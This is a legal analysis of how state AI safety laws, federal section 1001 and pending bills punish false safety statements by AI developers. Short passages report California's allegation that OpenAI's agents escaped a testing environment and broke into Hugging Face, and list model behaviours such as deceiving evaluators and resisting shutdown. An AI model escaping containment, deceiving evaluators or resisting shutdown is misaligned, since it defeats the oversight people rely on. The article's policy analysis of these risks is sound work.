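The texts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require an oath or the words "under penalty of perjury" on frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports or registrations. They also don't require a senior executive to sign these documents, although the final version of SB 1047 did.

New York's registration is the filing most likely to resemble a sworn form. The state opened an online portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act lets the responsible office decide the form and manner of the filing, so the office could ask for a signed declaration even though the legislature didn't require one.

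A declaration of that kind would do little for safety, because the act only requires the registration to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office can ask for more, but a company that lied about its tests would normally do so outside the registration.

The penalty for false registration details differs from the main one in that the office can impose it after a hearing, without going to court, and the exemption for honest and reasonable statements does not apply. The penalty is $1,000 for each day the company fails to correct the information, so it would take almost three years to reach $1 million. Illinois copied this system but requires companies to renew their registration every year instead of every two years.

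A false statement could still lead to criminal charges even if it wasn't made under oath. The RAISE Act leaves other laws in force, and New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to knowingly offer a document containing false information for filing with a public office. A prosecutor could try to use that law against an executive who sent the state an invented risk summary. A similar California law, section 115 of the Penal Code, might apply to filings under SB 53, but it is unclear what counts as an "instrument", as it was under SB 1047.

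Federal criminal law might apply as well. All three states let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following an approved federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. A developer that did so would probably be reporting to a federal agency, and a deliberate lie in the report could be a crime under section 1001.

#### Other bills since SB 1047

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, came closer to SB 1047's idea of certification. It would require a developer that made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency to file a certification of that agreement with the state Attorney General. The bill would make it a violation to include a materially false or misleading statement or to "omit a material fact".

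The certification in SB 3444 would be much easier to check than the one in SB 1047. An executive would vouch for the existence and terms of an agreement, which the federal agency could confirm, instead of estimating how much harm a model might do. The express ban on omissions would also make clear, at least for the certification, that leaving something out is a violation, which is uncertain under SB 315.

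CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the three enacted laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of a growing consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### What auditors have to vouch for

Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. That section includes the ban on false statements, so, read literally, the law requires the auditor to consider whether the company told the truth as well as whether it followed its framework.

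The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The report must explain any material departures from the law's requirements, and the lead auditor must sign it, "certifying the results of the audit".

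As under SB 1047, an audit would probably reveal that the company ran only seven of its ten tests. The company would then have to publish the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send a copy to the Attorney General. The law also requires companies to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make it easier for outsiders to check claims about models.

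SB 315 sets no penalty for an auditor who lies, because its ban on false statements and its penalties apply to developers. If an auditor knowingly certified that a test had taken place when it had not, the state would need another law to penalize him. The final version of SB 1047 was stricter on this point, because it let the state seek penalties from auditors who lied.

A developer that lies to an honest auditor about following a framework could break the law even if it does so in a private meeting, because the ban on such false statements isn't limited to public ones.

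### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The best-known allegation under SB 53 so far concerns missing information. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune).

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires, in May. According to Nolan and Forlini, the company said in the framework that it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine which precautions to take.

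OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no risk tiers for any of them. It did publish evaluations under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI released all three without publishing such an assessment.

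OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework is the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and its Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

If Fortune described the framework correctly, this answer is not very convincing. SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but requires it to follow them, as Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told the magazine. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it seems to have left required information out of its transparency reports, which must summarize assessments under the framework and their results. OpenAI's best defense would be that its published evaluations made the same assessments under another name, but that would be hard to argue in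 the case of loss of control.

Either failure could bring a penalty, but neither is a false statement. OpenAI did not claim to have published the risk tiers, and anyone who read the documents could see they were missing. That is how an outside group without subpoena powers was able to make the complaint.

OpenAI's reply could still lead to a false-statement claim. SB 53 bans materially false statements about complying with a framework, and OpenAI's claim to be complying with SB 53 implies that it was following its own framework. If a court found that it wasn't, the Attorney General could argue that the reply was a separate violation. OpenAI would answer that it had honestly expressed confidence in a reasonable reading of its obligations. That defense would probably succeed unless internal emails showed that OpenAI's own staff disagreed with that reading.

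### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's office said in the September announcement that it was monitoring the broader AI industry's compliance with California law. His November lawsuit against OpenAI, however, centered on the July cyberattack in which hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In part of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The office says OpenAI assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the testing environment. The state still has to prove these claims.

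The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta could still argue that OpenAI violated SB 53, since a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the violation of another law. But the older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 provides only for a money penalty against the developer, while Bonta is also asking for court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models. Under the older laws, he doesn't have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage.

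SB 53, California's frontier AI law, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's older consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law, allows up to $2,500, so it would take 400 violations at the maximum to reach the same amount. But if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, OpenAI could owe far more under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53.

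## How does federal law punish false statements to the government?

Section 1001, the federal law against lying to the government, requires no oath and applies to every subject the government deals with. Prosecutors could therefore use it against an AI company that lied to the government, even if Congress never passed an AI law.

### Three forms of the crime

The statute, which PolicyRisk's *§1001 Statements or Entries Generally* reproduces, covers three kinds of conduct:

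- concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device"
- making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement
- making or using a document while knowing that it contains a statement of that kind

If an executive writes to a federal agency that her company ran ten safety tests when she knows it ran seven, a prosecutor could charge her with making a false statement or using a false document. If she says it on the phone, only the false-statement charge applies.

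Until 1934, the federal ban on false statements covered only people who meant to cheat or defraud the government. Congress then dropped that requirement. The change matters for safety reports because a company that lies in one probably wants to avoid scrutiny rather than take public money.

Federal agencies do not have to warn people that lying to them is a crime. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to exempt people who simply answer "no" to an investigator's incriminating question. Justice Department policy is not to charge a suspect who merely denies guilt, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the policy does not protect people who volunteer a detailed false story. It also excludes people who approached the government to get a benefit, such as an executive who filed a false report to win approval for a new model.

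### Literally true answers

Nobody can commit the crime by answering a question so ambiguous that it has no clear meaning even in context.

The harder cases involve true statements that deceive. *Bronston* protects them in perjury cases, but a footnote in the decision suggested a stricter rule for fraud. According to the footnote, the law goes "rather far" in punishing false impressions created with true statements, because the speaker usually chooses and arranges those statements.

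Lower courts have generally allowed the literal-truth defense under section 1001. In *United States v. Moses* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to uphold a conviction for a statement that was "true on its face". Jack Townsend, who writes books on tax procedure, had told his readers that the defense did not apply. In Federal Tax Crimes' *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025), he concluded that it does and corrected his text.

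The defense works only if the statement is indisputably true, and courts read words in context. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in *Lee v. United States* describes a man who called himself the "father" of his stepchildren on their passport applications. He argued that the word was too ambiguous to support a conviction. The court disagreed, because a passport application is a formal document and he was neither their birth father nor their adoptive father. An executive who wrote that her company had "completed" a test that her staff had abandoned halfway would have similar trouble using the defense.

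### What *Thompson* suggests about half-truths

The Supreme Court returned to misleading statements in March 2025, in a case under section 1014 of Title 18. That law bans false statements meant to influence certain lenders and agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, a company collecting debts for the FDIC billed him for $269,120.58, including interest. He phoned to dispute the bill and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan alone.

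A jury convicted Thompson, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because it read section 1014 to cover misleading statements. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), all nine justices rejected that reading. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that "false" means "not true", that some misleading statements are true, and that Congress had written "false or misleading" in other laws when it wanted to cover both. His example of a true but misleading statement was a doctor telling a patient that he has done a hundred of these surgeries, when 99 of those patients died.

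The Court sent Thompson's case back for the appeals court to decide whether a jury could reasonably have found his words false in context. Justice Alito gave the example of a girl who has eaten twelve cookies. When her mother asks if she ate them all, she says "I ate three". Her words are literally true, but they are false as an answer because she is implying that she ate only three. Justice Jackson thought the appeals court had little left to do except uphold the conviction, since the trial judge had told the jurors to convict only if the statements were false.

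*Thompson* interprets section 1014, so it does not settle what section 1001 means. Townsend suspects that the decision will make the literal-truth defense "at least marginally more palatable" in section 1001 cases. That seems about right, because section 1001 does not use the word "misleading" either, so Roberts's main argument applies to it too.

A prosecutor could reply that section 1001 also bans "fraudulent" statements, while the ban in *Thompson* did not include that word. But this may not help much. In a case about a health-care law with nearly the same wording, the trial judge told jurors that a fraudulent statement is one the speaker knows is untrue and makes to deceive. Under that definition, a true statement could not be fraudulent. The ban on concealment is a better way to reach half-truths, though it also has a limit.

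A University of Alabama law note, *Thompson v. United States* (2026), agrees with the result but raises the concern that lower courts will now judge words in isolation. By contrast, the Department of Justice's May 2025 *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in *Bell v. United States*, a section 1001 case, cited *Thompson* to show that context matters. The defendants, two men who ran a business selling Iraqi currency, had lied to federal agents about how they promoted it and argued that their answers were merely ambiguous. The appeals court upheld their convictions, holding that a defendant can rely on the ambiguity of a question as a defense, but not on the evasiveness of an answer.

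An agency that wants to be able to punish half-truths about AI safety should ask precise questions. "Did the model fail any test?" leaves much less room for an answer that is true but deceptive than "Please describe your testing".

### When silence is a crime

Section 1001 punishes concealment only if the law required the person to disclose the fact. The statute does not mention such a duty, but courts require one.

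In the leading case, *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official asked ethics officers for advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist but did not tell them everything relevant. A federal appeals court threw out his concealment convictions because no law required him to tell them the rest.

The duty must also be specific. In *United States v. White Eagle* (2013), another appeals court held that a federal employee's general obligation to report waste, fraud and corruption was not enough. A statute or regulation must require the person to disclose particular information to a particular recipient. The person must also have had fair notice of the duty, as a third court held in *United States v. Harra* (2021).

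Prosecutors can use the concealment charge against someone who answers a regulator selectively. *USA vs Gregory Craig* concerns a lawyer whose firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine. The Justice Department asked about his work to find out whether he had to register as a foreign agent. In 2019 a grand jury charged him with scheming to conceal how much he had done to publicize the report, but a trial jury acquitted him.

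Whether an AI company's omission is a crime could depend on the wording of a federal reporting rule. If a rule requires companies to report every failed safety test, deliberately hiding one could be a crime. A company that writes to an agency voluntarily can usually leave out a failed test, as long as the letter contains nothing false.

### Whether the lie could have mattered

In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a case about revoking a man's citizenship, the Supreme Court adopted the usual test of materiality, whether a statement could influence the body that receives it. The Court applied the same test to section 1001 in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) and held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement is material.

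Courts have disagreed about whether a lie can be material when the government already knows it is false. In *Lee*, an immigration officer told investigators that he had never made unauthorized searches for his relatives in a government database. The agent questioning him already had a printout of the searches. The trial judge acquitted the officer on that charge, reasoning that the lie could not have been material because the agent knew it was a lie.

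That ruling is hard to reconcile with the usual test, which is whether a statement could influence a reasonable decision maker. A federal appeals court had said in *United States v. Clay* (2016) that a false statement can be material even if the decision maker knew it was false. So a company that misreports its test results could still be punished even if the agency already has the logs.

### Knowingly and willfully

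"Knowingly" covers both a speaker who knew the statement was false and one who, in one court's words, "averted his eyes from the likely falsity".

The meaning of "willfully" changed in practice in 2014. Until then, the Justice Department had argued that a defendant acted willfully if she deliberately made a statement she knew was false. Most federal appeals courts agreed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. On March 10, 2014, the department told the Supreme Court that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew her conduct was unlawful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2014) reported that the department made this concession in two cases about section 1035, the health-care law modeled on section 1001, and that the concession also applied to section 1001.

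In *Ajoku v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court set aside a conviction because of a concession by the government and sent the case back, without ruling on the meaning of "willfully". The appeals court then ordered a new trial in *United States v. Kelechi Ajoku* because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of the word.

The stricter definition is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because the defendant must know that lying was unlawful in a general sense but not which statute she was breaking. In *Lee*, the evidence of this knowledge was that the officer had a law degree, had worked for the federal government for years and had signed a form warning that his answers could be used against him. Prosecutors would probably find similar evidence against a senior executive whose lawyers had reviewed her filing. An agency warning printed above the signature line would also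 help them, though the law does not require one.

Courts also disagree about whether the speaker must have intended to deceive. An archived Justice Department manual, *910. Knowingly and Willfully*, quoted a decision that required this intent, and the Congressional Research Service includes the requirement in its summary of the law. But in 2014 the department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in *Natale v. United States* argued that neither section 1001 nor section 1035 requires intent to deceive. The brief acknowledged that a minority of appeals courts disagreed about section 1001.

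John Natale, a surgeon, recorded more complicated operations than the ones he had performed. The jury acquitted him of fraud but convicted him of making false statements, and he received ten months in prison. His case shows why it can matter whether prosecutors must prove intent to deceive, but that question would rarely decide a case about AI safety. An executive who knows that her report is false and that lying in it is illegal almost certainly wants the agency to believe it.

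### What counts as a federal matter

A matter is within an agency's jurisdiction if the agency has the power to act on it. The Supreme Court adopted this broad reading in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), in which a man had falsely told the FBI that someone had kidnapped his wife. His lie fell within the FBI's jurisdiction because the FBI has authority to investigate kidnappings, even though it cannot issue binding decisions about them. By the same logic, the law could cover false statements to an agency that tests AI models, even if the agency has no power to block their release.

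The speaker does not have to know that the matter is federal. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a defense contractor's employee lied on a security form he gave to his employer. He said he had not known that the form would go to the Defense Department, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew. So an engineer who falsifies a test record could be guilty if the company later uses it in a federal filing, even if he did not know it would. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

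#### Congress and the courts

Section 1001 covers only two kinds of statements to Congress:

- Administrative matters, such as contracts, payment claims and documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress.
- Investigations and reviews that a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress conducts under its own authority.

An executive who lies to a Senate committee investigating her AI company's safety tests could face charges under section 1001. She probably could not be charged under it for sending a single senator a false letter arguing against a bill, because the section covers statements to Congress only in administrative matters and in authorized investigations or reviews. In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), a federal appeals court held that section 1001 did not cover a false statement to a Capitol Police officer that had nothing to do with a congressional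 investigation.

The law also exempts what parties to a court case and their lawyers submit to the judge. A developer that lied in a brief while defending itself in a federal lawsuit would not violate section 1001, though the judge might penalize it or it might face other charges.

#### Statements to state agencies

A lie to a state agency can be a federal crime if the matter involves federal money or federal regulation. Courts have upheld convictions for false payroll reports that a contractor gave to a state transportation agency for a federally funded highway, and for false statements to a state fire official during a joint investigation with federal agents. In *United States v. Starnes* (2009), which concerned a federally funded housing project, the court found it sufficient that the federal housing department could have exercised authority over the project.

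Courts disagree somewhat about the limits of section 1001. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2004), a different appeals court held that the section did not cover a lie to a private company about its contract with the federal government.

A risk summary that a developer sends to California only because SB 53 requires it would normally fall outside section 1001, because the state wrote the requirement and no federal agency has to act on the summary. That could change if a federal agency paid for the state's review or took part in it.

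### How a company becomes liable

A company is generally liable for a crime that an employee, executive or not, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Federal appeals courts have upheld section 1001 convictions of companies on this basis, including in *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985) and *United States v. Oceanic Illsabe Ltd.* (2018).

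Suppose the head of testing forges a results table so that the company can meet a federal deadline, and the chief technology officer honestly relies on it in her report. She has committed no crime, but he could be guilty of the false statement in her report, because federal law punishes someone who deliberately causes another person to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself. The company could be guilty too, because he was doing his job and acting partly for its benefit.

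A company is harder to convict if no single employee lied. An engineer might know that the company ran only seven tests but not that an executive reported ten, and the executive might believe that ten was correct. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about reports of large cash transactions, a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew and attribute all of it to the bank. But courts have been reluctant to combine employees' states of mind for crimes that require intent to deceive, so a prosecutor would probably need to find at least one person who knew that the report was false.

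This gives companies a questionable incentive to keep the people who write federal reports away from the people who run the tests. The rule on deliberate ignorance somewhat limits that incentive. If an executive avoids asking the engineers because she suspects what they would tell her, a jury can treat her as knowing the answer, and her knowledge is attributed to the company.

### Prison, fines and the comparison with perjury

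The five-year maximum rises to eight years if the offense involves terrorism or certain sex crimes. Actual sentences are often much shorter. The officer in *Lee* received two years of probation and a $500 fine for falsely denying that he had helped pay for his wife's massage parlor. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended sentence depends heavily on how much money the lie cost or was meant to cost, so a false safety report that caused no financial loss would start near the bottom of the scale.

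A court can fine a company up to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offense, whichever is greater. If a false report let a company release a model two months early and earn an extra $200 million, the fine could reach $400 million, which is 400 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Prosecutors would have to show that the gain came from the false report.

Federal perjury has the same maximum prison term but is usually harder to prove, partly because section 1621, the general statute, requires more than one person's testimony. Since 1976 that section has covered written statements signed under penalty of perjury as well as lies under oath. Section 1623 applies only to proceedings connected with a court or grand jury. It does not require corroboration and allows a conviction when two sworn statements contradict each other so completely that one must be false, but it gives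 witnesses a limited defense if they take back a lie. The literal-truth rule applies to both sections. It was established in the case of Samuel Bronston, who was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and replied that his company had once had one. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because his answer was true, even though he had also had a personal account. Adding "under penalty of perjury" to a federal safety form would therefore not raise the maximum prison term for a lie, though it would help show that the signer knew lying was illegal.

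### The four signers under section 1001

The four executives from the discussion of California perjury would mostly face the same outcomes if they had sent their statements to a federal agency with authority over AI safety. The main differences are the proof needed and the outcome for the executive who signed without reading.

A chief technology officer who honestly reported a low risk of a major cyberattack would not be guilty of making a false statement, even if criminals later blacked out a city. If she had privately thought the risk was high, a prosecutor could point to *Bell*, in which an appeals court upheld currency sellers' fraud convictions for inventing odds. The court compared the sellers to someone who sells lottery tickets by promising a one-in-ten chance of winning when the real chance is one in a million.

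The executive who knew that her company had run only seven of its ten tests would be easier to convict in one respect, because a single credible witness could be enough. But prosecutors would have to prove that she knew lying was unlawful, which California's model perjury instruction does not list as a separate element. Correcting the report a week later would not undo the crime. A very quick correction might help her, because one appeals court threw out a conviction after finding that a statement the defendant had promptly tried to correct was not material.

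Federal law is more lenient than California law toward an executive who signs a document without reading it. In California, she could be guilty of perjury even if everything in the document was true. Under section 1001, the document must contain a false statement, and she must have known it was false or deliberately avoided finding out. If she was in a hurry and had no reason to suspect a problem, she is probably not guilty under section 1001.

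If the executive had volunteered the statement that her model "passed nine tests for biological weapons risk", leaving out the tenth test, which it failed, she would probably still escape a false-statement charge. If the agency had asked whether the model passed all its tests, her answer would resemble the girl's answer about the cookies, and a jury could find it false. She could also face a concealment charge if a federal rule required her to report the failed test and she deliberately arranged the report to hide it.

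## Which AI company reports does federal law reach?

Section 1001 covers nearly everything an AI company tells the Commerce Department about a model's safety, even when the company reports voluntarily. Staying silent is usually legal, but it could be a crime from early 2024 to January 2025, when the government required developers of the largest models to report to it. Two House bills would bring back mandatory reports. Neither would create a new crime for lying in them, and one might make it harder to prosecute a company that lied.

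### The compulsory reports of 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun compelling developers to report.

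Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies and sets its own penalty of up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine for willfully failing to provide it.

An executive who sent the department invented test results risked five years in prison under section 1001, while one who refused to send results risked one year under the Defense Production Act. The heavier penalty for lying makes sense, because a refusal at least warns officials that something may be wrong.

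An executive who reported good test results but left out a bad one faced more legal risk in 2024 than she would now. A concealment charge requires a specific duty to disclose, and the order's list included red-team results. But the order was directed at the department, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the department's own demand to the company covered the missing test.

The department's surveys of defense suppliers, which use the same power, typically end with a certification that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the signer's knowledge, along with a warning that willful false statements are a crime. The word "complete" helps prosecutors because a signer who knowingly leaves something out has also made a false statement.

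In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it planned a training run above the threshold, or a very large computing cluster, within the next six months. The department would then have sent the company questions about safety tests and security, to be answered within 30 days. Such precise questions would probably have made lies easier to prosecute.

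Critics doubted that a law about defense production covered safety tests of commercial software. That doubt might have justified challenging the reporting requirement in court, but it would not have excused a false answer. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer convicted under section 1001 of lying in a sworn statement later argued that the law requiring the statement was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not overturn his conviction on that ground.

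President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The revocation ended the duty to report but did not excuse earlier lies. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so someone who knowingly filed a false report in June 2024 could be charged until June 2029.

### Voluntary testing

Since then the main channel has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models before release. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Center early access, and that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations. The companies can withdraw at any time, and the Center cannot compel them to disclose anything.

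Section 1001 can still apply when a statement is voluntary. The man in *Rodgers* chose to call the FBI about a kidnapping, but lying to the FBI was a crime. Likewise, an AI company that chooses to describe its safety tests must tell the truth, even if it didn't have to describe them.

The Center probably has jurisdiction, because it is part of a federal department and tests models as official business. A defense lawyer might argue otherwise, since no statute sets up the testing program.

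Federal law is less likely to punish silence than a false statement, because a voluntary agreement that a company can leave at any time is unlikely to create a duty to disclose. A company whose model fails a safety test can withdraw from the program to avoid questions about the failure.

A company might also give the Center a safer version of the model than the one it plans to sell. An engineer who writes "this is the release version" and knows that it isn't has made a false statement, but if he sends the model without describing it, a prosecutor has no statement to quote to the jury. The Center could easily fix this by asking for a signed description of every model it receives.

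#### The framework of June 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a second voluntary channel, through which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly.

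If officials are in effect deciding whether a model can go on sale, prosecutors can easily show that a false safety claim could influence them. Government pressure makes a lie easier to prosecute in that respect, but it does not create a legal duty to disclose, so a company that withholds a bad result may anger the White House without committing a crime. Similarly, a developer that failed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, as the White House demands, would not violate section 1001, but it probably would if it falsely told officials that it had hired one.

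The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department in connection with export license applications. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum under section 1001. The ban would cover safety test results that a developer submitted to support an application. The developer would have trouble defending a half-truth, because the act expressly covers misleading statements.

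### False statements under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has several false-statement rules, which apply to different documents. Its lightest duties apply to every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

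| Document | Who writes it | What the bill bans | Civil penalty for breaking the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report on a new model | Every frontier developer | Knowingly inaccurate statements and false impressions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Incident report to Commerce | Every frontier developer | No specific ban on falsehood | None specific to falsehood |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | No specific ban on falsehood | None specific to falsehood |
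| Registration | Large developers | False information | $10,000 per day |
| Response to an outside safety assessment | Very large developers | Material misrepresentations and omissions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside safety assessment | A licensed verification organization | Knowing material misrepresentations and omissions | None, but it can lose its license |

The bill bans lies in the public reports but not in the confidential ones. The confidential incident reports and risk summaries go directly to a federal official, so section 1001 already covers them. It is less certain that section 1001 covers a report on a company's website. A prosecutor could argue that the report is a federal matter because federal law requires it and because the company must send the official an unredacted copy if it redacts anything. The civil ban would avoid that dispute.

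The ban on "a false impression" would also cover more than section 1001 does. An executive who reported nine passed tests and left out a failed tenth would have a fairly good defense to a criminal charge, but her company would probably owe a penalty if that statement appeared in its transparency report.

If a false transparency report stayed online for 100 days and a court treated the violation as continuing, the maximum daily penalties would total $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single false statement in California. The company would argue that it made the statement only once, on the day of publication, and the bill doesn't settle the question.

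The bill does not require any executive to certify anything. The closest equivalent to SB 1047's certification is a statement that the outside verifier's lead assessor must sign, saying that the assessment is accurate and "does not omit any material information". The bill does not fine a verifier who lies, but section 1001 would apply because the assessment goes to the Commerce Department. As with the defense surveys, the promise of completeness would help prosecutors punish an omission.

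The only new crime is willfully violating an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. An executive who told the Commerce Department that her company had switched off the model, when it was still running internally, could be charged with disobeying the order and, under section 1001, with lying about it.

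### How the AI Incident Reporting Act could protect a liar

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous behavior and capabilities. These include a model's attempts to deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or break into other systems. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers and could impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

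The bill has no certification requirement and no separate ban on false statements. A deliberately false report would probably still violate it, because a developer must submit "a detailed description of the activity". The department could also subpoena people and question them under oath, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide for. An engineer who lied in that testimony could face a federal perjury charge.

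Read literally, a clause in the bill meant to encourage candor would block a section 1001 case against a company that lied in its report. The clause would bar anyone from using a report in "any civil or criminal action" against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the bill's own requirements, and a prosecutor can hardly prove that a report contained a lie without showing it to the jury. The protection is sensible in a lawsuit about the incident itself, since companies will write more openly if their words can't be used against them.

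The general federal immunity statute, which protects witnesses whom a court orders to testify, makes an exception for perjury and false statements, but Moran's bill has no such exception. A court might still decide that Congress could not have meant to protect lies, and the clause's heading could support that reading because it mentions only civil actions and administrative proceedings. Adding the exception would be much safer than relying on a court to reach that conclusion.

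The clause protects only the developer. Prosecutors could still charge the executive who wrote the false report, unless she met the bill's definition of a developer.

### The June draft and Anthropic's proposal

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released in June (Roll Call, 2026). The draft included tougher criminal penalties for AI-assisted fraud, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Those penalties are a response to scams and would add little to section 1001 for a developer that misreported its tests.

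Two other parts of the draft would have mattered more for false reports. One would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, which would have removed the argument that the Center lacks jurisdiction. The other would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, which is a serious gap because employees are the most likely to know that a report is false.

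In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation. The framework recommends that developers certify to a government agency every year that they have complied with their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. It would also ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, required evaluations and required disclosures. This is consistent with the company's position on SB 1047.

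A lie in that certification could be a crime even though the framework mentions only civil penalties. The certification would go to a federal agency, so section 1001 would apply unless Congress made an exception. Many executives might find section 1001 easier to accept than a perjury clause, although its maximum prison term would be longer than California's for perjury.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said the bill translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Cimino added that the bill did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, so the framework is not a reliable guide to every clause.

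Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft let outside evaluators certify themselves without a license or any standards to meet. An evaluator that knowingly gave the Commerce Department false information about its independence could still violate section 1001. But a poorly qualified evaluator that honestly thought it was competent would not be lying, and a licensing system would be much better at excluding it.

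### Would federal law replace the states' rules?

The FRONTIER Act would probably displace the false-statement bans in California, New York and Illinois. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

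A state could reply that the obligation to tell the truth is not new, because fraud law already required it. This argument is reasonable when applied to outright lies. It is weaker when applied to SB 53's rule that even a sincere statement must be reasonable, because that rule requires more of developers than fraud law usually does.

If the state bans no longer applied, the public would lose protection against lies in blog posts, interviews and sales presentations, because the federal ban covers only transparency reports. It would gain protection against lies in the transparency reports of smaller companies, because the state penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million and the FRONTIER Act has no revenue minimum for those reports. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue for the federal penalties themselves.

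General state laws that do not target AI developers would survive. California could therefore keep using its Unfair Competition Law, as it is doing in its case against OpenAI. State laws against filing false documents would survive too, but they would cover fewer documents if developers no longer had to file safety reports with the states. Because the bill bars states from *enforcing* the displaced laws, a developer could argue that California had lost the right to sue under SB 53, even over a lie told in 2026.

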